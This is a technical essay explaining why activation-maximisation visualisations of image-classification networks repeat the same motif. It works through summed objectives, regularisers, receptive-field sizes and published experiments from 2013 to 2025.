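# Why activation-maximisation images repeat the same motif

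## What the repeated motifs are and how the images are made

Activation maximisation is a way to find out what part of a trained image-recognition network responds to. A program starts from a meaningless image and changes its pixels a little at a time until that part responds as strongly as possible. The finished picture often repeats the same motif many times. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of "beacon", one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A typical training photograph in that category shows a single lighthouse, but the synthesised images show many lighthouses or patches of lighthouse. Several earlier groups' images had this repetition, and images from the paper's new method had it to a lesser degree.

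The repetition matters because people read these images as descriptions of what a network has learned. If an image shows many lighthouses because of something in the network, the network may not have learned that lighthouses appear one at a time. That conclusion doesn't follow if the repetition comes from the way the image was made.

### The parts of the network

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolution slides a small filter (a grid of learned weights) across the image and records how well the patch at each position matches the filter. One filter's responses at all positions make up a channel. A layer has many channels, and the next layer runs its own filters over them. Pooling shrinks the result, usually by keeping the largest response in each small window. The stride is the number of pixels that a filter or pooling window moves between neighbouring outputs,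 and a layer's total stride is the product of the strides up to that layer. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it.

Much of the early work relied on AlexNet, a network from 2012. According to the figures in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. Each of three pooling stages then doubles the total stride, to 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels. The receptive field grows from 11 pixels at the first layer to 163 at the fifth convolutional layer and 355 at the class outputs. The last figure includes padding at the borders, so it exceeds the width of the input, which is 227 pixels in the closely related network that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used. A class output can therefore respond to the whole image.

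"Unit" here means whatever response the program maximises. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a channel's response at one location (a single-position objective) from its response summed or averaged over locations (a channel objective), and uses the channel objective for most of its images. For a class, the usual target is the logit, the output before softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because a program can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were less visually prominent.

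### How the optimisation works

Write $a(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to an image $x$, and $R(x)$ for a penalty that is large when the image looks unnatural. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big).$$

The usual starting point is random noise. The program runs the image through the network and reads off $a(x)$. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the response would change if that pixel changed slightly. This is the same calculation that trains a network, except that training adjusts the weights, and here the weights stay frozen while the pixels move. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write one step as

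$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the size of the two moves. The program repeats the step until the response passes a threshold or the allotted steps run out. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 300 iterations; Olah and his co-authors used 2,560.

Gradient ascent only finds a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, and nothing in the method controls the overall composition. In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe how a typical step for an "ostrich" output both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and draws new fragments of ostrich elsewhere. This happens because the gradient combines both changes, and the program can't apply them separately.

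The penalty is meant to prevent high-frequency noise. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues maximised a "bell pepper" output without a penalty and got such noise, but the network classified it as a bell pepper. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that optimisation without such constraints still often produces high-frequency artefacts.

Researchers call the remedies regularisers, and four of them come up constantly:

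- Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas.
- Blur smooths the image slightly at each step, so that fine noise can't accumulate.
- Jitter shifts the image by a random offset before each step, so that the result has to work at several alignments.
- Fourier parameterisation has the program adjust the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels, with a scaling that stops the fine frequencies from dominating.

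Not all of these methods add a term $R(x)$ to the formula. Jitter changes the network's input, and the Fourier method changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. People combine these methods in practice. In the simpler original recipe from 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman penalised only the sum of squared pixel values and started from a blank image rather than noise.

Recent papers still use this procedure. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defines it with the same gradient step and frozen weights, for a single neuron or a channel. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and uses a penalty on large pixel values, a total variation penalty and random image transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the sum of several neurons' activations minus a weighted regulariser. It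 uses a Fourier variant that fixes the strength of each frequency and optimises only its phase, which is roughly where the waves line up.

Regularisers reduce repetition less than one might hope. Total variation compares adjacent pixels, so it can't distinguish a second lighthouse from any other set of edges. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that hand-designed penalties of this kind effectively match only the local statistics of natural images. In the 2016 experiments, for example, jitter gave crisp, high-resolution pictures but didn't remove the repeated fragments. Very heavy smoothing was an exception, since it tended to leave one blurry object in the middle of the canvas (the full image under optimisation). The number of copies therefore depends on the search settings as well as the network.

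### Three kinds of repetition

Papers in this area use "repetition" or "repetitive patterns" for at least three things.

The most striking kind of repetition is a set of copies of a recognisable object or body part, such as a lighthouse, ear, eye or beak. Each copy has an outline, so one can count the copies and measure their spacing, the distance in pixels between neighbours. The copies often differ in size or angle.

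Repeats are harder to count in a continuous texture such as fur, feathers or scales, which may cover the canvas with no point at which one copy ends and the next begins. This repetition may not be a distortion, since textures are repetitive by nature and a unit that detects fur should produce a lot of it. But this kind isn't always easy to tell from the first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, whose synthesised image had eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

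Another repeated motif is the checkerboard artefact, a fine, pixel-scale grid with no recognisable content. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to strided convolutions and pooling, each of which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient's magnitude during backpropagation. They say they don't fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form.

The fine noise and the larger motifs may have different causes. Smoothing and jitter suppress much of the fine noise, but the ostrich heads survive both. If one mechanism produced everything, the remedies should work on everything. This isn't proof, because a grid too faint to notice could still influence where larger motifs settle. Still, evidence about checkerboards doesn't necessarily apply to larger motifs such as lighthouses.

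### Reports from 2013 to 2025

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made the first class images for ImageNet convolutional networks in 2013. They noted only that different aspects of a class's appearance turn up in a single image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune drew attention to the repeats in those images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), using a fox's ears as their example. They had seen repeated patterns in images they had made with an evolutionary algorithm, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. From this they inferred that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features and not the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had properly learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of ears.

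Other groups soon described similar images. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, described the 2013 class images as composites, with object parts of different styles throughout. Mahendran and Vedaldi could easily pick out several parts, or even several whole instances, of the target object in their images for classes such as tree frog and goose, but called the results "fragmented and scrambled". They took this as a sign that the class outputs are highly invariant to occlusion and changes of pose.

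Their paper also has a result that complicates any explanation based on maximisation alone. In a related technique, inversion, the program looks for an image that produces the same responses at some layer as a given photograph. Because the program has a fixed target to match, it isn't rewarded for pushing a response ever higher. Yet when they inverted photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey from a late layer of a deeper network, VGG-VD-16, they got multiple copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and scales. That layer responded in nearly the same way to the original photograph and to a scramble of its parts, so some of the freedom to repeat must come from the network itself rather than from maximisation.

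In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues listed repetition among the technique's persistent defects, citing "multiple ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces". They also proposed that parts of the canvas may drift towards different facets, the visually distinct kinds of image that activate one unit. Their newer images, which began from averages of similar training photographs, contained more coherent objects. Moving away from their earlier conclusion, they took this as support for the view that networks do learn global structure. In a 2019 survey, the same three researchers left the question open. Bell-pepper segments scattered over an image could mean that the network had learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or they could result from optimising pixels, because adding another local feature is an easy way to increase the response. I don't think the images alone can settle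 which explanation is right.

In *VITAL*, the most recent report, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) state that current methods still often yield repetitive patterns. They compared class images for two much newer networks: ResNet50, a deep convolutional network, and ViT-L-32, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another. Two standard Fourier-based methods gave highly repetitive results on both. They judged the images by eye and were proposing a rival method, which matches the statistics of real photographs. Still, their comparison agrees with a decade of earlier descriptions and shows that the problem isn't limited to AlexNet and its relatives.

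### Four candidate explanations

The literature suggests four sources for the repeats:

- The training photographs may themselves contain several copies of the motif, or show the object in many forms and positions, and the synthesised image puts that variety on one canvas.
- A unit may respond to a region much smaller than the canvas, which leaves room for more copies and limits how many fit.
- Strides and pooling pass the gradient back to some pixels more strongly than to others, at regular intervals, and the image can take on that grid.
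- An objective that adds up responses over many positions goes up with each further copy of whatever the channel detects.

These factors can all act together. In an image full of eyes, the training photographs might explain why the motif is an eye, the summed objective why it repeats, the receptive field how closely the eyes are packed, and the strides why their spacing is slightly regular.

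## Why a summed objective rewards extra copies

The summed objective is the easiest of the four candidate explanations to work out on paper. How much an extra copy adds to the total depends on how the image is constrained, and under some constraints the copy adds nothing.

### What each objective adds up

*Feature Visualization* lists five objectives: one channel's response at one position, the same channel's responses at all positions, the squared responses of an entire layer (the DeepDream objective), a class logit, and a class probability. The article uses the channel objective for most of its images, but its notation doesn't specify whether the responses are summed or averaged. On a canvas of fixed size, the same image maximises both, since the average is the sum divided by the number of positions. The choice matters if a penalty is added, because dividing the responses makes the penalty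 relatively heavier.

A channel applies the same weights at every position, so moving a motif by a whole number of strides shifts the channel's grid of responses without changing the values, except near the borders. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer this grid has 13 × 13 positions, so a channel objective there adds up 169 responses. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel in that layer that responded to human and animal faces despite changes in scale, pose and lighting. If a picture has one face on the left and another on the right, they activate positions on the corresponding sides of the grid, and the objective includes both sets of responses. If the faces are so far apart that no position's receptive field contains them both, each adds exactly what it would add alone.

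With a single-position objective, a copy outside the receptive field adds nothing, because the gradient there is zero. A second copy inside the field may or may not help. If the network keeps only the largest response in a pooling window, a second, equally strong copy in the same window makes no difference.

A logit is also a single number, but in many networks there is a sum inside it. GoogLeNet and ResNet50 average every channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions before they compute the class outputs. Write $a_c(p)$ for the response of channel $c$ at position $p$, $P$ for the number of positions, and $W_{kc}$ for the weight that connects channel $c$ to class $k$. The logit is then

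$$z_k = b_k + \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \sum_c W_{kc}\, a_c(p),$$

where $b_k$ is a constant. The inner sum is a class score for one position, and the logit averages these local scores. For such a network, then, maximising a logit is much like maximising a channel. Class images for Inception-V3, which has the same averaging step, are at least compatible with this: *Human-aligned Deep Learning* shows several patterns side by side in them when the input is 3.5 times the usual size, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports. AlexNet is different. Its class outputs sit on top of layers that have separate weights for each position, so nothing in the design guarantees that a second lighthouse counts as much as the first. Training may still produce something close to that, since the photographs show lighthouses in different places.

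The class probability has a ceiling. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give its gradient, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} = s_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right),$$

with $s_k$ for the probability of class $k$. As $s_k$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0 and the two terms in the bracket cancel. Once the network is nearly certain, a further copy barely changes the objective. A logit has no such ceiling, and the program can go on raising it.

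### Counting the copies

The arithmetic below uses an idealised filter for illustration. The squares of the filter's weights add up to 1 (unit norm), and its response to a patch is the sum of each weight times the pixel under it. The copies don't overlap, and the total includes only the responses where the filter is centred on a copy.

Suppose first that the only restriction is that pixel values must stay within a fixed range. Each copy can then be as strong as the first without weakening the others, so $n$ copies score $n$ times as much as one, and the highest-scoring image has as many copies as fit.

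Now limit the image's total energy, the sum of its squared pixel values, to $E$. With a single copy, the best image is a scaled version of the filter itself and scores $\sqrt{E}$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has the same one-copy result: under a penalty on squared pixel values, the maximising image is roughly the filter. If $n$ copies share the energy equally, each has $E/n$ and responds with $\sqrt{E/n}$, which makes the total

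$$n\sqrt{E/n} = \sqrt{nE}.$$

Extra copies still raise the score, but by less than before, since it takes four copies to double it. They help because strengthening an existing copy has diminishing returns. Raising one response from 10 to 11 takes 21 units of energy ($11^2 - 10^2$), while adding a new copy with a response of 1 takes one unit.

Most published methods use a penalty instead of a fixed budget, and a penalty restrains copies even less. The 2013 recipe subtracts $\lambda$ times the energy from the score, so a copy with response $c$ contributes $c - \lambda c^2$, which is at most $1/(4\lambda)$. A second copy contributes the same amount, because the first doesn't reduce the energy available to the second. The total for $n$ copies is again $n$ times the score of one.

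Squaring the responses removes the advantage of extra copies under a fixed budget, because each of the $n$ copies contributes $E/n$ and the total is $E$ for any $n$. Other influences, such as the starting noise, then determine the number of copies. If the pixel range is the only limit, $n$ copies still score $n$ times as much as one after squaring.

Real networks also have something like a threshold. A filter's output usually passes through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, and a negative bias means that weak matches produce no response at all. If every position loses an amount $b$ in this way, the total for $n$ copies is

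$$\sqrt{nE} - nb,$$

as long as each copy is strong enough to pass the threshold. This is greatest at $n = E/(4b^2)$. With $E = 100$ and $b = 1$, the best number is 25 copies, which score 50 − 25 = 25, while one copy scores 10 − 1 = 9. Beyond that point each copy becomes so faint that the threshold takes away most of its response.

| Copies | Pixel range only (one copy = 10) | Shared energy | Shared energy, squared responses | Shared energy, threshold of 1 |
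|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 16 |
| 25 | 250 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 64 | 640 | 80 | 100 | 16 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Not every sum over positions produces repetition. With both a threshold and squared responses, one strong copy scores higher than many weak ones with the same total energy (81 for one copy, 25 for 25 copies together). The objective rewards extra copies only when the next unit of energy would raise the sum more in a new copy than in an existing one.

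The illustration leaves out the positions between the copies, where the filter only partly overlaps a motif. If the objective summed a purely linear filter's responses at every position, positive and negative responses would cancel, and the total would depend only on the image's average colour (borders aside). A rectifier prevents this by discarding the negative responses. The illustration also assumes room for 25 copies, which depends on the canvas and on the effective receptive field, the central region that appreciably affects a unit.

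### A case with a proof

One simple kind of unit has an exact answer that does include the overlapping positions. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) studied it in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* to understand why some networks with random, untrained weights recognise objects surprisingly well. The unit applies one $k \times k$ filter at every position in a region of $n \times n$ pixels, squares the responses and adds them up. They proved that it responds most strongly to regular stripes, even when the filter's weights are random.

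The theorem concerns images of norm one (a fixed energy budget) and circular convolution, in which a filter that runs off one edge of the region continues at the opposite edge. Under these conditions, an image that maximises the response is

$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{n}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi m v}{n} + \frac{2\pi s h}{n} + \varphi\right).$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the pixel coordinates, and $(v, h)$ is the frequency at which the filter is strongest, in cycles across the region in each direction. The phase $\varphi$, which sets where the stripes begin, can take any value.

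In the proof, the convolution is a matrix $C$ and the response is $\|Cx\|^2$. Every row of $C$ is a shifted copy of the same filter, so the Fourier transform splits the problem into separate frequencies. A wave that goes into the filter comes out at the same frequency, scaled by the filter's strength at that frequency. For an image made of several waves, the response is therefore an average of the squared strengths, weighted by the image's energy at each frequency. This average is largest when all the energy is at the frequency where the filter is strongest. Since pixel values are real numbers, the best image is a cosine. It can have any phase, because shifting a wave doesn't change its energy.

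If the filter is strongest at frequency zero, which corresponds to its average value, the best image is flat. If several frequencies tie for strongest, mixtures of them do equally well. An earlier version of the paper by Saxe and colleagues shows that a tie has probability zero when the filter's weights are independent draws from a continuous distribution.

Most networks don't wrap around at the edges. For a filter that has to stay inside the region, the 2011 paper proves that some sinusoid comes within $4k^3\|f\|^2/n$ of the best possible response, where $\|f\|$ is the norm of the filter. The gap shrinks as the region grows because only positions near the border differ. But no image of norm one can produce a response above $k^2\|f\|^2$, so the bound is uninformative unless the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. The example images in the paper use a 6-pixel filter in a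 20-pixel region, so the region is slightly too small. Even so, according to the earlier version, the computed best inputs with and without wrap-around differ markedly only near the border.

The theorem settles the tie in the squared case, because a pattern that covers the whole region does at least as well as any set of separate copies once the overlapping positions count. Since the theorem holds for random filters, it also shows that a repeated pattern can arise without any training photographs. However, it applies to stripes rather than eyes or ears, and there is no such theorem for a deep channel, which is a long chain of filters and rectifiers. Saxe and colleagues also built networks with a different random filter at each position, which breaks the property that the proof relies on, but they compared only classification accuracy, not the best inputs.

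### How a gradient step draws a new copy

An image with 25 copies may score highest and still be hard to reach by small changes. The two kinds of update that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016, sharpening old ostriches and starting new ones, explain how the program gets there. For a summed objective one can see this in the gradient, which is itself a sum:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_p a(p) = \sum_p \frac{\partial a(p)}{\partial x}.$$

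Positions over an existing ostrich contribute changes that sharpen it, and those over a patch that faintly resembles one contribute changes that strengthen the resemblance.

Random noise contains many faint resemblances to the motif, and any of them can grow into a copy. After a rectifier, positions with a response of zero contribute no gradient, so a new copy has to begin where there is already some response. Merging two half-drawn ostriches would usually mean first erasing part of one, which gradient ascent doesn't do because it lowers the score. The number of copies in the finished image may therefore depend partly on how many resemblances the noise contained. It isn't clear how strong this effect is. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that four runs from different noise gave images that differed in geometry and style, but according to the 2019 survey, different starts often lead to similar results.

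Yosinski and colleagues describe the same process for objectives in general. Even when some pixels already show the main object, the gradient at the other pixels is usually not zero, so those pixels also change towards some pattern that slightly raises the response. The researchers tried to suppress this by setting pixels to zero if they had small values or contributed little to the response. In one of their four preferred settings, the program zeroed the 90% of pixels with the smallest contributions. Some of the resulting images showed only sparse outlines of the important regions.

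The 2016 paper has a few examples of new copies appearing next to old ones. Nguyen and colleagues started the optimisation from real photographs of ostriches instead of noise. In both ostrich examples, the program redrew the scene with more than one ostrich. When they maximised the "fishing reel" output from a photograph of a fish, the program added more fish and no reels. These are a few hand-picked cases, but they fit the account well.

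The same group then tried to prevent new fragments from forming, using a method called centre-biased regularisation. It runs in five phases. The first three, of 150 steps each, begin with very heavy smoothing and enlarge the image from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels, while the network sees only patches close to the centre. The last two, of 30 and 10 steps, use only the central 127 × 127 pixels of the gradient, which sharpens the object without drawing others around it. The images had far fewer duplicated fragments, although the method didn't guarantee a single object. One would expect this if the repeats come from updates away from the main object. But the method also changes the smoothing, the step size and the image size, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement, and the comparison was by eye.

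### Deleting copies by hand

None of this establishes that a trained classifier scores an image higher because of its extra copies. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on images from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the images with the highest class probability. In one version, a small formula turned each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The formula could contain sine functions, which easily produce repetition, so the repeats might have had nothing to do with the classifier. To check, the researchers removed some of the repeated elements by hand and had AlexNet score the edited images.

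When the researchers removed extra copies of the motif, the confidence often dropped a little, which they took to mean that the copies had raised it. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how many images they edited, how often the score fell or by how much on average. It also doesn't report a comparison in which they removed something other than a copy, so part of the drop could come from the editing itself.

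When an image's probability starts near 100%, a small drop in probability can also hide a large drop in the logit, which is the quantity that most activation maximisation uses. If deleting copies lowers the logit by 2 and the other logits stay the same, a probability of 99.99% falls only to 99.93%. The same loss would reduce a probability of 88%, about the median for these evolved images, to roughly 50%.

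Another comparison in the paper is even weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The median confidence reached 88.11% when the algorithm used formulas, but only 21.59% when it changed pixels independently, even with four times as many generations. Regular images scored much higher, but they are also easier for evolution to find, and regularity includes symmetry and smooth gradients as well as copies.

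### From extra copies to global structure

The conclusion that Nguyen and colleagues drew from this, that networks tend to learn local features and not global structure, depends on three premises:

1. Extra copies of a part raise the network's confidence.
2. Natural images rarely contain such repetitions, for example many pairs of fox ears.
3. A network that had properly learned the global structure of objects would give lower scores to images with these repetitions.

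The claim about natural images is plausible for foxes, but less so for classes whose photographs often show groups. The deletion experiment gives some support to the claim about confidence. The weakest step is the assumption that a network with a good grasp of foxes would penalise extra ears. Training teaches a classifier to tell classes apart, and no other ImageNet class consists of foxes with too many ears, so extra ears are not evidence for another label. Elsewhere, the paper similarly argues that a model that only assigns labels can be very confident about images far from anything in its training data, and that recognising such images as strange would take a model of how likely the image itself is.

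A logit can include one term for local parts and another for their overall arrangement. Adding ears raises the first term, so the total can go up even if the arrangement gets worse. A higher score for extra ears shows that local parts count for a lot, but arrangement may still affect the score.

The same three researchers soon published evidence against their earlier conclusion. In 2015, with two colleagues, they combined several regularisers, tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept the four that worked best together. Some of the resulting beetles had structure that spanned more than 100 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that earlier constraints on the image had been too weak, and that the weights encode a jaguar's four legs to some extent as well as its spots. They chose the most interpretable pictures for display, so the results don't show how common such images are.

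The 2016 paper's case for global structure rests partly on images that started from averaged photographs, which could have supplied some of the layout. The 2019 survey notes that, in general, a powerful constraint on the image makes it hard to tell whether a feature comes from the constraint or from the network. The centre-biased images are better evidence. Smoothing and a preference for the middle of the canvas may explain why there is one object and why it is centred, but they contain no information about the shape of a milk can. When the method produced a recognisable milk can without starting from an averaged photograph, that shape must have come from the network.

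## How receptive field and canvas size limit the number of copies

A summed objective can reward 25 copies only if the canvas has room for them. The room each copy needs depends on how much of the image affects a unit, because a unit can't respond to a second eye or lighthouse outside its receptive field. This predicts the spacing between copies fairly precisely, which the summed objective alone doesn't, but there are some counterexamples.

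### Calculating the receptive field

The size of a receptive field depends only on the kernel sizes (the widths of the filters and pooling windows) and the strides. For a network whose layers form a single chain, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the formula

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $r$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels, $k_l$ is the kernel size of layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs to layer $l$. A kernel that spans $k_l$ neighbouring inputs therefore widens the field by $k_l - 1$ times this distance. A kernel of size 3 adds 2 pixels in the first layer, but 32 pixels in a layer where the product of the earlier strides is 16.

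For AlexNet the sum runs as follows, with "conv" for convolutional layers and "pool" for pooling layers:

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Distance between inputs | Added to the field | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
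| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) gives the same sizes for the convolutional layers of a nearly identical network with a 227-pixel input. A conv2 unit covers less than a quarter of the image's width, while a conv5 unit covers almost three quarters. Neighbouring conv5 positions are only 16 pixels apart, so their fields share 147 of their 163 pixels in that direction. The next layer, fc6, is fully connected, so each of its units takes input from every position of pool5. Those positions form a 6 × 6 grid with 32 pixels between neighbours, and each has a field 195 pixels wide, so an fc6 unit's field is 195 + 5 × 32 = 355 pixels wide.

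In some later networks, even the convolutional units have receptive fields larger than the image. Araujo and his co-authors calculated a field of 212 pixels for the last convolutional stage of VGG-16, slightly less than the 224-pixel input. They got 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-V3, though both networks usually take inputs no more than 299 pixels wide. If every pixel in the field counted equally, those two networks would have little room for independent copies.

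### Why the centre of the field counts most

The pixels in a unit's receptive field don't influence it equally. In a one-dimensional network with ten layers, a kernel size of 2, a stride of 1 and every weight equal to 1, the final unit has a receptive field of 11 pixels. A pixel's influence is the number of routes from it to the unit, which is 252 for the central pixel and only one for the pixel at each end.

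These route counts are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve (a Gaussian) as the number of layers grows. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the general case. They measured influence by the gradient of a unit's response with respect to each pixel. For $n$ layers with kernel size $k$, stride 1 and equal weights, the bell curve has a standard deviation of

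$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the depth, but the full field, $1 + n(k-1)$ pixels, grows linearly. With a kernel size of 3, going from 20 to 80 layers enlarges the field from 41 to 161 pixels but only doubles the standard deviation, from about 3.7 to 7.3. The influential part therefore shrinks relative to the full field, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

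The exact result applies to linear networks. Luo and colleagues derived the same shape for the variance of the gradient when the weights are random with an average of zero, and they needed further independence assumptions to include rectifiers. They checked the scaling on artificial networks, counting a pixel as part of the effective field if its gradient was more than 4.55% of the gradient at the centre. The effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and its share of the full field fell as depth to the power −0.43 (predicted −0.5).

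Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues also trained a network with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) to label the parts of street scenes. The units of its top convolutional layer had a full field 505 pixels wide. Their effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterwards, still less than a third of the full width.

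Measurements from an AlexNet-type network matter more here because so many of the repeated motifs come from such networks. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the photographs that most activated each unit and covered part of each one with an 11 × 11 patch. They moved the patch in steps of 3 pixels, which made about 5,000 versions of each photograph, and recorded how much each version changed the unit's response. In the network trained on ImageNet, the regions that most affected the response were on average 51 pixels wide at conv3, 60 at conv4 and 70 at pool5, compared with full receptive fields of 99, 131 and 195 pixels. The standard deviation across units at pool5 was about 22 pixels.

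Long and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of test. They divided photographs into 16-pixel patches and replaced each patch with an average of patches that had similar network features. Although the features' receptive fields extended far beyond the patch, the eyes and nose of a cat were replaced by other eyes and noses in the corresponding places, so the features must have carried mostly local information.

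### What this predicts about spacing

A unit can't constrain how the image is arranged beyond the region that affects it. On a canvas wider than the effective receptive field, distant areas have almost no influence on each other's responses, so a separate copy of the motif can form in each.

For the full receptive field one can make this exact. If the fields of positions $p$ and $q$ have no pixels in common and each pixel only has to stay within a fixed range, then

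$$\max_x \big[a(p) + a(q)\big] = \max_x a(p) + \max_x a(q).$$

The program can solve the two problems separately, and what it draws for $p$ does not affect $q$. The separation is only approximate for the effective receptive field, because a faint influence remains.

A canvas larger than the receptive field leaves room for copies, but the program fills that room only if the objective increases with each copy. If the objective measures a single position, the canvas outside that position's receptive field keeps its starting noise.

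Now suppose that the program uses a channel objective and the canvas gets larger. The additional positions have the same filter weights as the old ones, so away from the borders nothing about the local problem has changed, and the same local pattern should continue into the new area. If a motif is $m$ pixels wide, its copies are $d$ pixels apart and the canvas is $W$ pixels wide, the number of copies that fit along one side is

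$$\left\lfloor \frac{W - m}{d} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

Suppose $m$ and $d$ are both 70 pixels, the measured width at pool5. A 227-pixel canvas holds 3 copies along each side, or 9 in total. A 454-pixel canvas holds 6 along each side, or 36 in total, at the same spacing. If the unit controlled the layout of the whole canvas, one would expect the larger canvas to show 9 copies twice as far apart, or a single object.

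The receptive field puts an upper limit on the spacing $d$. If two neighbouring copies are at least two field widths apart, a third fits between them without touching the field centred on either, so optimising a summed objective should fill the gap. There is no matching lower limit, because two motifs inside one field may weaken or strengthen the response, depending on what the unit detects. A face unit, for example, may respond more to two eyes than to one.

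The prediction also depends on how the image is constrained. It holds if the only limit is the range of pixel values, because added area can then hold more copies. With a fixed energy budget and a threshold, the best number of copies in the earlier calculation was $E/(4b^2)$, which doesn't depend on canvas size. Enlarging the canvas without raising the budget would spread the same number of copies over a larger area.

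### Evidence from larger canvases

There is very little direct evidence on how receptive field and canvas size limit the number of copies. The Inception-V3 images in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* come closest. On a canvas 768 pixels wide, classes such as lemon, ox and screw produced several features of the object at different angles and scales. At the centre of that canvas, a full receptive field of 1,311 pixels would reach every edge, so it can't explain why there was room for several features, though a smaller effective field could.

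However, the images don't test the prediction about spacing. The thesis used 10,000 iterations for them and only 1,000 for some of its other Inception-V3 images, so the canvas wasn't the only difference. It doesn't report the number of copies or the distance between them. The copies also appear at different scales, whereas copies of a strictly repeated local pattern should be about the same size.

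*Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position* (2015) compares images optimised for a single position with images optimised for the same channel at many positions at once. Using many positions gave a larger pattern, as expected, but the pattern also had different features and a more realistic style. For one higher-level channel, the result was much easier to interpret than the single-position images. A channel image is therefore more than repeated copies of the single-position image, because neighbouring receptive fields overlap so heavily that the program has to find a pattern that suits many positions together.

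AlexNet's fully connected layers accept only images of a fixed size, so a larger canvas has to reach its class outputs in pieces. The version of jitter that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 feeds the network random 227-pixel crops of a 272-pixel canvas. All possible crops share a central area 182 pixels wide, and one object there could produce a high score in every crop. On a canvas of 454 pixels or more, no area is common to all the crops. An image that scores well in every crop would then need several objects, even if the network responded much more strongly to one object than to several. Extra copies on such a canvas therefore wouldn't show that the unit had a small receptive field.

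### Units that cover the whole image

AlexNet's class outputs are also the clearest counterexample to the simple form of the explanation. Their receptive field covers the entire 227-pixel input, yet class images still contain several lighthouses or ostrich heads.

Yosinski and colleagues, and later Nguyen and colleagues, report that convolutional units often produce a single centred object, whereas fully connected units are more likely to produce several. This difference also seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if a larger receptive field gave a unit more control over the arrangement, because fully connected units would then produce fewer copies.

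The choice of canvas may partly explain the number of copies. For convolutional units, Nguyen and colleagues maximised one position and showed an area the size of its receptive field. Influence is strongest in the middle of the field, so one would expect a single centred object. Using a channel objective on a full canvas could produce many copies from the same channel.

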